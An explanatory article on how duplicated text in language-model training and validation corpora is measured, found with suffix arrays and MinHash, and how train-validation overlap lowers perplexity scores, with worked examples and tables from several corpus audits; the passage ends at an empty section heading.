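# How duplicated text in training and validation data affects language-model perplexity and generalisation

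## Perplexity, held-out text and kinds of duplicate

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train language models on very large collections of web pages, books, news and computer code, and measure progress by how well a model predicts text they set aside beforehand. Both the training text and the text set aside usually contain duplicates, such as syndicated news articles, legal notices and pages generated from templates. When the same passage appears in both, the model's score overstates its ability to predict new text, and repetition within the training text also changes what the model learns.

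### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are short strings such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a sentence about the water of Walden Pond being "so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" should get a high probability and "refrigerator" a very low one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

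Cross-entropy loss measures how far the model falls short. For each token, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, then average over the text:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.46 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

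Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains it as the geometric mean of the number of real choices open at each token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 nats and a perplexity of 3. Another model gives red a probability of 0.8, and green and blue 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue", its loss is 0.64 nats and its perplexity is 1.89, although three words remain possible at every step. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and equal probabilities across a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens give 50,000.

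Because perplexity is an exponential, perplexities are combined by averaging the losses and then exponentiating. Two texts of equal length with perplexities of 10 and 40 have losses of 2.30 and 3.69, which average 3.00, so their joint perplexity is 20, not the plain average of 25. For the same reason, a fixed difference in loss changes perplexity by a fixed percentage. A rise of 0.09 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.09 = 1.094, an increase of about 9%, whether the starting point is 10 or 40. For small differences, each hundredth of a nat changes perplexity by roughly 1%.

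Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of English into 250 tokens of four bytes each, which is about the usual size according to *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A model with a loss of 3 nats per token then has a total loss of 750 nats on the passage. If a different tokenizer splits the passage into 200 tokens, a model that uses it and loses 3.75 nats per token has the same total loss. The two models give the passage the same probability, but their perplexities are 20 and 43. Bits per byte (bpb) removes this discrepancy by dividing the total loss in bits by the length in bytes. Here 750 nats are 1,082 bits, so both models score 1.08 bpb.

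Bits per byte does not fully correct for differences between tokenizers. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that assigned equal probability to every token in their vocabulary. These models had learned nothing, so they should have scored the same, but on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the best bits per byte. This problem does not arise when the models being compared share a tokenizer, as they normally do in studies of repetition.

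### Why developers hold text out

Developers fit the model's parameters on a training set. They use a validation set to compare versions and choose settings during development, and they keep a test set for a final measurement. Jurafsky and Martin advise running the model on the test set only once or very few times, because a developer who keeps checking the result will end up tuning the model to that text. "Held-out text" covers both the validation and the test set.

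A model's score on held-out text estimates how well it would predict new text. The estimate is sound only if the held-out text resembles the text of interest and no copy of it was in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin call training on the held-out text "data contamination" and warn that it makes perplexity artificially low.

Training loss can stand in for held-out loss while every batch of training text is new to the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, treated smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss because their runs used fewer tokens than the corpus contained. This no longer works when text is repeated, because on the tenth pass over a text, part of the low loss comes from the nine earlier passes. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, deliberately repeated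 whole corpora and therefore reported loss on a held-out set.

Generalisation means a low loss on new text, while memorisation means a low loss on particular training texts that does not carry over to comparable unseen texts. Jurafsky and Martin show memorisation in a very simple model that predicts each word from the previous three, using counts from Shakespeare's works (about 885,000 words). It generated the sentence "It cannot be but so", which comes directly from *King John*. The training text contains only six continuations of "It cannot be", so the model is likely to produce a verbatim quotation.

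Memorised text helps a model generalise when it recurs in the text of interest. A model that has stored a famous verse will do well on next year's web pages that quote it. Most boilerplate from a defunct shopping site will not reappear, so memorising it is unlikely to help.

### Exact, near- and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is text that recurs word for word, either as a whole document or as a passage in documents that otherwise differ. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence of wedding-decoration advice appears 61,036 times in the training part of C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages.

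Near-duplicates differ in only a few words. Lee and colleagues show two C4 pages that advertise flights in the same sentences but differ in details such as the route (Halifax to Basel in one, Maui to Dubrovnik in the other), the customers' country and the number of weekly flights. A search for identical documents misses this pair. No natural line separates near-duplicates from merely similar texts, so researchers have to choose a threshold, and their counts depend on it.

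A semantic duplicate has the same meaning as another text but different wording. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses translations as its main example, since an English article and its Chinese version may share almost no tokens. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming example, in which a test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution uses a stack. The training data contain a function that does the same job with quite different code, calling itself on each inner list.

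Spiesberger and colleagues define duplicates more broadly than Kazdan and colleagues do, counting a training item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition includes more general problems as well as rewordings. Counts based on it therefore measure something different from counts of paraphrases or translations.

### Where a duplicate sits

The wedding sentence is a convenient example because it also occurs 61 times in C4's validation set. It is duplicated within the training set, within the validation set and across the two, and each kind of duplication has a different effect.

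Duplicates in the training set change what the model learns. Training minimises an average over all training tokens, so a sentence with 61,036 copies has 61,036 times the weight of a sentence that occurs once. The copies also take up training that could have gone to other text. If the held-out text is clean, a worse score means that the model has become worse at predicting new text. The test set in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) contained none of the repeated text.

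When text appears in both the training and validation sets, validation perplexity partly measures memorisation. For example, a model might have a loss of 3.0 nats per token on new text and 0.5 on text it has memorised. If 5% of the validation tokens are memorised text, the measured loss is 0.95 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.875. Perplexity falls from 20.1 to 17.7, an apparent gain of 12%, although the model is no better at predicting new text.

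Duplicates within the validation set count the same text several times, even if that text was not in the training data. A repeated template lowers the average loss if it is easy to predict and raises it if it is hard, and the score depends on fewer distinct texts than its token count suggests. The wedding sentence appears in only about 0.02% of C4's validation examples, so by itself it barely changes the result. Developers can reasonably leave such repeats in, since the web is repetitive and they may want a score for the web as it is, but that score measures something different from one that counts each text once.

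These places are connected because developers usually collect a corpus first and split it afterwards, so repetition in the original collection easily becomes train-validation overlap. Suppose a corpus contains two copies of an article and a developer picks 1% of the documents at random for validation. If one copy lands in the validation set, the other has a 99% chance of landing in the training set.

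Deduplication removes all but one or a few copies of repeated text, whereas decontamination removes training text that overlaps with evaluation text. Deduplicating only the training set leaves at least one copy of each text there, and that copy can still match a validation document. Lee and colleagues dealt with both problems at once. When a text appeared in more than one part of a dataset, they kept the copy in the validation or test set and removed the one in the training set.

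### Describing how much text repeats

Five quantities describe a training run with repetition. N is the number of model parameters. D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. U is the number of unique training tokens, counting each passage once however often it recurs; it is not the vocabulary size. The repeat count R is the number of times the model trains on a text, including the first, so R = 1 means no repetition. The repeated fraction f is the share of training tokens that comes from repeated text.

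When every repeated text has the same R, U = D × (1 − f + f/R). Hernandez and colleagues trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens, and in one set of runs they held f at 10% while varying R. The table shows the calculation for two of these runs and, for comparison, a run with no repeats and a run of four epochs, where an epoch is one pass over the whole training set.

| Training budget, D = 100 billion tokens | f | R | Distinct text that repeats | U |
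|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text fresh | 0% | 1 | none | 100 billion |
| 1% of the budget, seen 10 times | 10% | 10 | 1 billion | 91 billion |
| 0.01% of the budget, seen 1,000 times | 10% | 1,000 | 10 million | 90.01 billion |
| One corpus, seen for four epochs | 100% | 4 | 25 billion | 25 billion |

In both runs with f = 10%, the model trains on 10 billion tokens of repeated text. The runs differ by about 1% in unique tokens but by a factor of 100 in repeat count. Reporting only that "90% of the training text was unique" therefore leaves out whether the rest was a large body of text seen a few times or a small one seen many times.

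Published formulas do not all count repeats the same way. Muennighoff and colleagues use R_D for the number of epochs after the first, as do Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, so their R_D = 3 corresponds to R = 4.

### The basic scaling law

To judge what repetition costs, researchers need to know what loss the same run would have reached on fresh text. The difference between the two is the excess loss. Where nobody has trained the comparison run, a scaling law can supply an estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

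L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an ideal model of the text, since natural language is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, since N parameters cannot capture every pattern even with perfect training. B/D^β is the loss added by limited training. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively.

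*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, which gives a loss of about 1.94 nats and a perplexity of about 6.9.

The constants are known less precisely than they are reported. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, estimated β at 0.37, and its values of E and β differed significantly from the original ones. The method of counting parameters matters much less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three methods and got nearly the same fit with each.

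Lovelace and colleagues stress that the formula applies to training in which every token is new. D counts all tokens processed, whether new or repeated. Even a single epoch can repeat text, because the corpus may contain undetected duplicates.

Suppose Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens had been four epochs over 350 billion. With the original constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats if a repeated token helps as much as a new one. If the three extra epochs had no effect, the loss would be the same as for 350 billion tokens seen once, about 2.01 nats, and perplexity would be about 8% higher than in the first case. A loss above 2.01 would mean that the repetition had made the model worse.

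## How duplicated text is found and how much of it corpora contain

Comparing every pair of documents in a corpus would take far too long. C4, for example, has about 360 million documents, which make about 65 million billion pairs. Developers instead use two faster searches, one for passages repeated word for word and one for whole documents that are nearly the same. Both date from the 1990s. Lee and colleagues ran them on four language-model corpora in 2021, and developers still use them on current corpora, with different settings.

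### Finding repeated passages

A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes, in alphabetical order of the suffixes. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with the word "banana":

| Starting letter | Suffix | Letters shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
| 4 | ana | 1 |
| 2 | anana | 3 |
| 1 | banana | 0 |
| 5 | na | 0 |
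| 3 | nana | 2 |

Sorting places suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The suffixes that start at letters 4 and 2 share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word. Lee and colleagues applied this method to a corpus by joining all documents into one long sequence, building its suffix array and comparing neighbours in a single pass. They recorded a repeated passage wherever two neighbours began with the same 50 or more tokens. Building the array for C4 took under 12 hours on one 96-core machine.

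Lee and colleagues chose the 50-token threshold by judgement. A low threshold would flag ordinary English, because short strings such as "at the end of the" recur in unrelated texts. They measured how often a string of a given length occurs again in the same corpus, and found that the curve bends at about 10 tokens. They then inspected 25-token matches by hand, found no false positives, and doubled the length to be safe. Because the match must be unbroken, the search misses every copy of a template that changes a name every 30 tokens.

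### Finding near-duplicate documents

The second search treats a document as a set of n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words; Lee and colleagues used runs of five. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in either.

Suppose two 100-word pages differ in a single word near the middle. Each page has 96 five-word runs, five of which contain that word. The pages share 91 of the 101 distinct runs across both, a similarity of 0.90. With two changed words far apart, similarity falls to 0.81, and with three to 0.73. Longer runs make the measure stricter. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a search with 13-word runs. At that length, a single changed word lowers the similarity of these pages to 0.74.

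MinHash estimates this similarity without comparing the full sets. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. The program applies one hash function to every n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest number. Two documents get the same smallest number if the n-gram with the smallest number across both documents occurs in each of them, and the probability of that equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions to produce a list of numbers called the document's signature. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions.

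Comparing all the signatures in pairs would still take too long, so the program divides each signature into bands. Two documents become a candidate pair only if they agree on every number in at least one band. With b numbers per band and r bands, the probability that a pair with similarity s becomes a candidate follows in three steps:

- All b numbers in a given band agree with probability s^b.
- No band agrees completely with probability (1 − s^b)^r.
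- At least one band agrees with probability 1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

Lee and colleagues used r = 450 bands of b = 20 hashes each. For two documents with similarity s = 0.7, a single band matches with probability 0.0008, but the chance that at least one of the 450 bands matches is 0.30. That chance is 0.995 at s = 0.8 and only 0.0004 at s = 0.5, so the formula acts as a soft threshold whose position depends on b and r.

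Other developers have put that threshold elsewhere. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports 14 bands of 8 numbers. *UltraData-Code* (2026), on a collection of program files, reports 17 bands of 15, and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), on Somali web pages, 16 bands of 4. The formula gives these probabilities of a match:

| Bands × numbers per band | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
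|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 × 20 | 0.0004 | 0.30 | 0.995 | over 0.999 |
| 14 × 8 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.92 | over 0.999 |
| 17 × 15 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 16 × 4 | 0.64 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

A pair of pages with a similarity of 0.7 is almost certain to match under one setting and very unlikely to match under another. N-gram length also differs between corpora, so the same two pages have different similarities depending on the corpus.

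Published settings also contain mistakes. *SomaliWeb v1* swaps the letters b and r, and gives a probability of 0.984 at s = 0.8, although its own formula gives more than 0.999. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe their 9,000 hashes as 20 bands of 450. That setting would catch only about 20% of pairs with a similarity of 0.99, so they probably meant 450 bands of 20.

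Many developers check the candidates before deleting anything. Lee and colleagues kept candidate pairs whose actual Jaccard similarity was above 0.8, then required an edit similarity above 0.8 as well. Edit similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer document, where edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one document into the other. Unlike a set of n-grams, it reflects the order of the whole text. One C4 pair with an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8 consists of two advertisements for parking, one near a restaurant called Pop Tacos and the other near Il Sole.

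Without such a check, what counts as a duplicate depends only on the bands. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes both approaches. The model's developers computed exact similarities for web pages but not for academic PDFs. For the PDFs they used the 14 × 8 setting, which gives a pair with a similarity of 0.7 a 56% chance of matching.

Finally, the program links all matching documents and treats each connected group as a cluster, so two documents in the same cluster may not resemble each other. Developers usually keep one document from each cluster. *K2-V2* reports that small clusters typically hold versions of one page, such as a staff list, that its owner edited over the years. Each version may match the next while the first and last have little in common. In that case, keeping only the newest version discards some text that occurs nowhere else.

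### The 2021 audit

Lee and colleagues applied both searches to C4, RealNews (31 million news articles), LM1B (30 million single sentences of news commentary) and the English part of Wiki-40B (2.9 million Wikipedia pages).

| Corpus | Training documents with a near-duplicate in the training set | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training set | Training tokens in a passage repeated within the training set | Validation tokens in a passage that also occurs in the training set |
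|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 4.60% | 7.18% | 1.38% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 14.35% | 19.4% | 3.37% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 4.92% | 0.76% | 0.019% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 0.72% | 2.76% | 0.67% |

The first two columns of percentages count documents and the last two count tokens, so they are not directly comparable. In LM1B, about 5% of sentences have a near-duplicate, but 90% of all sentences are too short to contain a 50-token match, even if the whole sentence recurs. The two searches largely agree in C4, where 77% of the training documents removed by the near-duplicate search also contained a repeated 50-token passage.

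In RealNews and LM1B, a validation document is about as likely as a training document to have a copy in the training set, as expected from random splitting. Similarly, the wedding sentence appears in about 0.02% of the examples in both C4's training set and its validation set.

Most clusters in C4 were small. About 1.8 million contained two documents, while 280 contained more than 5,000 and the largest contained 250,933. The average rate of 3% therefore includes many texts that appear twice and a few that appear thousands of times.

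C4 and RealNews had already been filtered for duplicates, but with methods that required exact matches in fixed places. C4's method hashed each paragraph and deleted paragraphs whose hash had occurred before. Changing one place name in a paragraph changes its hash, so template pages were not removed. The wedding sentence was probably also missed because its repeated part starts mid-sentence, and different words before it would change the paragraph's hash.

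RealNews's creators looked for duplicates by comparing only the first 100 characters of each article. Lee and colleagues show a Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia that appears twice, once with a photo caption in front. The two copies are otherwise the same, but the caption changes the first 100 characters, so the comparison does not match them.

### Corpora of 2025 and 2026

Duplication rates in recent audits are much higher, mainly because the audited collections are larger and less processed. C4 comes from a single monthly web crawl in 2019. Developers now combine around a hundred crawls from Common Crawl, a public web archive that repeatedly collects many of the same pages.

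*Olmo 3* reports that 104 web crawls yielded 38.7 billion documents after filtering for language and quality. Removing exact copies cut this by 67%, to 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. Deleting repeated passages of at least 500 bytes then removed another 14% of the text.

*K2-V2* reports a much smaller share of exact duplicates. An exact search reduced its 48.83 billion documents, drawn from 99 crawls and other sources, to 40.21 billion, a cut of 17.7%. However, this search was local and did not compare every document with every other, so many exact copies it missed went on to the near-duplicate search, which covered the whole corpus. The English web part of the finished corpus has about 6.4 billion documents, which suggests that the near-duplicate search removed far more than the exact one. The gap between 17.7% and 67% is therefore weak evidence about how repetitive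 the two collections were.

The AI company Reflection began with 245 billion web pages for its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 97 billion documents remained after its developers extracted the text and removed exact copies. They then removed near-duplicates, which cut the tokens in the four English and technical categories by 52.6%, from 111.0 trillion to 52.7 trillion. They used MinHash to find candidates and edit distance to check them. They accepted some false positives for speed, and in some very repetitive clusters they deleted lower-ranked documents without a full check.

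The removal rate also depends on earlier cleaning. When Penedo and colleagues applied their strict method to existing corpora, C4 lost 7.6% and The Pile, a mixture of web text, books, papers and code, lost 45.3%. The Pile's creators had already removed near-duplicates, but with only 10 hashes per document. OSCAR-22.01, a web corpus distributed without deduplication, lost 60.8%.

### What cleaning leaves behind

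Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best measurement of the remainder in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They ran a near-duplicate search over a whole corpus, split the surviving documents into lines or sentences, and counted how often each one occurred. Before counting, they replaced numbers with a placeholder so that lines differing only in a date or price counted as the same.

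| Occurrences in the cleaned corpus | Share of text, by line | Share of text, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2 to 4 | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 to 20 | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

More than half of the sentences, counting every occurrence, appeared at least twice. Not all of this is copying, since people can write the same short sentence independently. A document-level search overlooks much of this repetition, because two long pages can share a menu, a copyright notice and several paragraphs without reaching a similarity of 0.8.

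Searching for passages helps, but building a suffix array for trillions of tokens takes a lot of computing resources, so developers usually split the corpus into parts, or shards, and search each one separately. This misses matches between copies in different shards. Wang and colleagues derive how many copies survive if documents are assigned to N shards at random and the program deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. Of a text's C copies, a fraction (1 − 1/N)^(C−1) remains on average. With 57 shards, the number in Olmo 3's passage search, 98% of the copies remain when C = 2 and 17% when C = 100.

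Unlike this model, the Olmo 3 search keeps at least one copy of each passage. If the assignment to shards was random, a passage with 1,000 copies would still occur about 57 times after cleaning. The search does not remove repeats shorter than 500 bytes, however many there are.

Overlap with validation text needs a different measure, because a short validation article may be contained in a very long training document. If the article has 200 distinct n-grams and the document has 10,000, including all 200, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.02. Beam's developers therefore calculated the fraction of a validation text's 13-token sequences that appeared in a training document, and deleted the document if the fraction reached 30% (*Beam Model Technical Report*). Smaller overlaps remain, and several training documents can each contain a different part of the same article. Searches for matching words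 also miss most paraphrases and translations, so researchers look for those by comparing meanings.

Some repetition is deliberate. *UltraData-Code* describes a rule that keeps half the files in each near-duplicate cluster. K2-V2's developers kept one document per cluster but recorded the cluster's size and trained more often on documents from larger clusters. They gave a weight of 3 to documents that originally had two to five copies, rising to 10 for those with more than 1,000. A corpus with almost no duplicate documents can therefore still produce a training run with R well above 1 for part of its text.

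### Which texts recur

Many exact copies come from repeated crawls of an unchanged page. Penedo and colleagues found so much overlap between crawls that they kept a list of addresses already processed and removed those pages from later batches. Other copies come from text shared between sites. News agencies sell the same story to many outlets, and each outlet adds its own headline or dateline. Lee and colleagues found that 92% of the 73,403 RealNews articles from one product-review site had near-duplicates.

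Templates produce the most extreme counts. One notice about downloading desktop wallpaper occurs 40,340 times in C4. On some commercial sites, every page in the corpus is a near-duplicate of another. Even Wikipedia has automatically generated pages, such as those on sports results. In K2-V2's corpus, clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually consisted of disclaimers, terms and conditions and similar standard text.

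Texts with few copies are more varied than texts with many. Wang and colleagues inspected samples by hand and found that lines with high counts were mostly menus, licences, advertisements and automatic messages, while lines with low counts included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and passages shared by different versions of a document. Among lines with similar counts, long ones were more often templates or copied passages, while short ones included titles and common phrases.

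Researchers disagree over whether copies are a sign of quality. K2-V2's developers gave extra weight to documents with many copies, reasoning that a page that persists for years is probably worth reading, whereas the inspection by Wang and colleagues suggests that the most frequent text is the least informative. Both can be right, since the first view concerns whole documents and the second concerns single lines. For example, a good article and the cookie notice beneath it may both survive through dozens of crawls. Documents with more than 1,000 copies received K2-V2's highest weight but made up less than 0.01% of its training mixture.

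Duplicates are not a random sample of a corpus, so removing them changes its composition. In Beam's data, the near-duplicate search removed 53.4% of the tokens in general English pages but only 36.0% in mathematical pages, so mathematics' share of the four categories rose from 0.78% to 1.05% before any quality filter was applied. The same bias affects validation sets. A validation document with a copy in the training set is more likely than average to be an advertisement, a template page or a syndicated story, and such text may be easier or harder to predict even for a model that has never seen the copy.

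## How overlap between training and validation text changes perplexity scores

Researchers can measure how much train-validation overlap affects perplexity by scoring a model separately on the validation documents that have copies in the training set and on those that do not. The difference between the two scores is hard to attribute to overlap alone, because duplicated documents also differ from other documents in how predictable they are.

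### Scores split by overlap

Lee and colleagues made this split for three models that other researchers released in 2019. Transformer-XL was trained on LM1B, and the two GROVER models, one smaller and one larger, were trained on RealNews. For RealNews, Lee and colleagues scored only the first 25,000 validation articles in each group.

| Model | Perplexity, text with a near-duplicate in training | Perplexity, text without one | Perplexity, whole validation set |
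|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL (LM1B) | 10.11 | 23.58 | 21.77 |
| GROVER-Base (RealNews) | 13.77 | 15.73 | 15.44 |
| GROVER-XL (RealNews) | 7.68 | 9.45 | 9.15 |

Perplexity on the whole validation set is lower than on the validation text without copies in the training data, by 1.8% for GROVER-Base, 3.2% for GROVER-XL and 7.7% for Transformer-XL. These models are now of historical interest, but the gaps still show how overlap affects perplexity.

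The perplexity on the whole validation set should follow from the perplexities on its overlapping and non-overlapping parts. For GROVER-Base, these are 13.77 and 15.73, which correspond to losses of 2.622 and 2.756 nats. Lee and colleagues found 14.35% overlap in RealNews, so the average loss is 0.1435 × 2.622 + 0.8565 × 2.756 = 2.737 nats. This gives a perplexity of 15.4, which agrees with the measured value. The same calculation gives 9.17 for GROVER-XL, close to the measured 9.15.

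For Transformer-XL, the calculation gives a perplexity of 22.6 instead of 21.77 when it uses the 4.92% overlap that Lee and colleagues report for LM1B. This may be because 4.92% is a share of sentences, whereas perplexity averages over tokens. To reach 21.77, overlapping sentences would have to supply about 9.4% of the tokens, and so be twice as long as the others on average. Lee and colleagues do not give the lengths, so this remains a guess. They also mention that the developers of GPT-2, an OpenAI model, had earlier put the overlap between LM1B's test and training sets at 13.2%, so the share depends heavily on how overlap is counted.

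Developers still split test data by its overlap with training text, mostly for benchmark questions. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, groups questions by how much of their text matches the training data in runs of 13 or 20 tokens. Questions with less than 20% matching text count as clean, and those with 80% or more as dirty. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the larger model scored 81.1 on 5,904 questions with no measured overlap. The report therefore concludes that contamination raised scores marginally at most.

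### Memorised text or easy text

A model can have lower perplexity on overlapping text without having memorised it. Many near-duplicates in C4 are template pages, and a model that has seen similar pages could predict a page's fixed wording well without having seen a copy of that page. There is less reason to expect this for syndicated news stories.

A model may have a lower loss on overlapping text because it saw copies of that text in training or because the text is easier to predict. To separate these explanations, researchers need to score the same overlapping text with two models that differ only in whether their training data included the copies. Suppose the model trained with the copies has a loss of 2.0 nats on overlapping text and 3.0 nats on other text. If the model trained without them has losses of 2.6 and 3.0 nats, then 0.4 nats of the first model's 1.0-nat gap come from easier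 text and 0.6 from having seen the copies.

Lee and colleagues made this comparison on C4. Models trained on deduplicated data had a higher perplexity on the overlapping text, so part of the effect there was memorisation. The researchers did not retrain Transformer-XL or GROVER, so the gaps in the table cannot be separated into memorisation and other causes. The effect of memorisation could even be larger than these gaps, because the duplicated text might have been harder than average for a model that had not seen it.

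Model size gives weaker evidence of memorisation. On the same articles, the gap between overlapping and other text is 0.13 nats for GROVER-Base and 0.21 nats for GROVER-XL. Larger models usually memorise more, which could explain the wider gap, but they may also be better at predicting text that follows a template.

### Measuring overlap by degree

The results of a two-way split depend on how much overlap researchers allow in text they count as new. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) instead calculated the score at a range of overlap thresholds. Their model, RETRO, looks up similar passages in a very large text database while it predicts. It can directly copy validation text that also appears in the database, so they needed to know how much of its advantage came from copying.

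Their method has four steps:

1. Split each evaluation text into chunks of at most 64 tokens.
2. For each chunk, retrieve the 10 most similar passages in the training data. The search compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model, BERT, computes from each passage.
3. Find the longest unbroken run of tokens that the chunk shares with any of these passages, and divide its length by the length of the chunk. The result, r, lies between 0 (no shared tokens) and 1 (the whole chunk occurs in the training data).
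4. Choose a threshold α, keep only the chunks with r ≤ α, and calculate bits per byte on them.

bpb(α) = (total loss in bits on chunks with r ≤ α) / (total bytes in those chunks)

For example, a 64-token chunk that shares a run of 16 tokens with the training data has r = 0.25. It counts towards bpb(0.25) and every higher threshold, but not towards bpb(0.125). At α = 1, bpb(α) is the ordinary score on all text. The curve's height at low α indicates how well the model predicts new text, and its slope indicates how much the overlapping chunks improve the score. If new chunks make up 90% of the bytes and score 0.90 bpb, and the other 10% overlap fully and score 0.40, the curve falls from 0.90 at low α to 0.85 at α = 1.

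Borgeaud and colleagues compared RETRO with ordinary models of similar size. On C4 and on Wikitext103, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles, loss fell for both kinds of model as the overlap threshold rose, and it fell more steeply for RETRO. On Curation Corpus, a set of article summaries deliberately excluded from the training data, RETRO's advantage was the same at every threshold. RETRO also did better than the ordinary models at α = 12.5%, where a 64-token chunk shares at most 8 consecutive tokens with the retrieved passages, so copying explains only part of its advantage.

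Leakage can strongly affect a single perplexity score. Borgeaud and colleagues trained a model without retrieval on Wikitext103's training set and measured a test perplexity of 22.96. When they added retrieval, perplexity fell to 18.97 with a database of 4 billion Wikipedia tokens, 14.95 with a tenth of MassiveText (their multi-source collection of training text), and 3.92 with all 1.8 trillion tokens of MassiveText. They attribute the last figure partly to copies of test passages that their deduplication had missed. The model could retrieve these copies from the database without having memorised them.

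Template text tends to have high r and may be easy to predict, so the slope of bpb(α), like a two-way split, may reflect how easy the text is rather than the effect of overlap. Comparing the slopes of two models gives better evidence, since both models predict the same chunks. The overlap measure also counts only unbroken runs of matching tokens. If a copied page has a changed word every eight tokens, no run is longer than seven tokens and the page counts as almost entirely new.

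### Duplicated code

Programmers often copy whole files between projects, so collections of code contain many duplicates. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, examined ten public collections whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies. Surplus copies still made up 4.7% to 68.7% of the files or functions. Allamanis found them by comparing the names and literal values in each file, and a manual check of 200 matched pairs found no false matches.

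The most detailed experiment used about 112,000 JavaScript files, of which 20.7% were surplus copies. Allamanis trained a small neural network to predict the next token of code and repeated the experiment on five random splits. One version trained on files that included duplicates, and Allamanis scored it on a test set that contained copies of training files, then again after removing those copies. Another version trained on deduplicated files.

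| Training files | Test files | Perplexity | Perplexity on identifiers | Accuracy | Accuracy on identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With duplicates | Some are copies of training files | 7.5 | 55.4 | 55.1% | 17.7% |
| With duplicates | No copies | 9.4 | 76.1 | 49.1% | 8.6% |
| Deduplicated | No copies | 9.4 | 82.3 | 49.2% | 8.3% |

Removing the overlap halved the model's accuracy on identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's first guess was right. Identifiers are hard to predict in new code but easy to reproduce from a copy. Overall accuracy changed by six percentage points, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.4 points across splits.

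The first two rows compare different sets of files, so easier text may again account for part of the difference. Many duplicates in this collection were configuration files or versions of the same file. However, Allamanis also varied the size of the network's internal representations and found that larger networks gained more from the overlap, as one would expect if they were memorising it. In the last two rows, which measure performance on new files, duplicates in training made almost no difference, apart from slightly lowering perplexity on identifiers.

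The size of the effect varied across tasks and models. For a program that predicts variable names, accuracy fell from 55.0% with overlap to 34.4% without it. For one that names functions, a combined measure of precision and recall fell only from 51.0% to 44.7%.

Whether to include duplicates when scoring a model depends on its intended use. Allamanis argues that a tool that completes code as a programmer types should be scored without duplicates, because programmers paste copied code instead of typing it. A tool that restores readable names in compressed JavaScript will often be run on copies of well-known libraries, so its test set should include duplicates.

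### The number of copies

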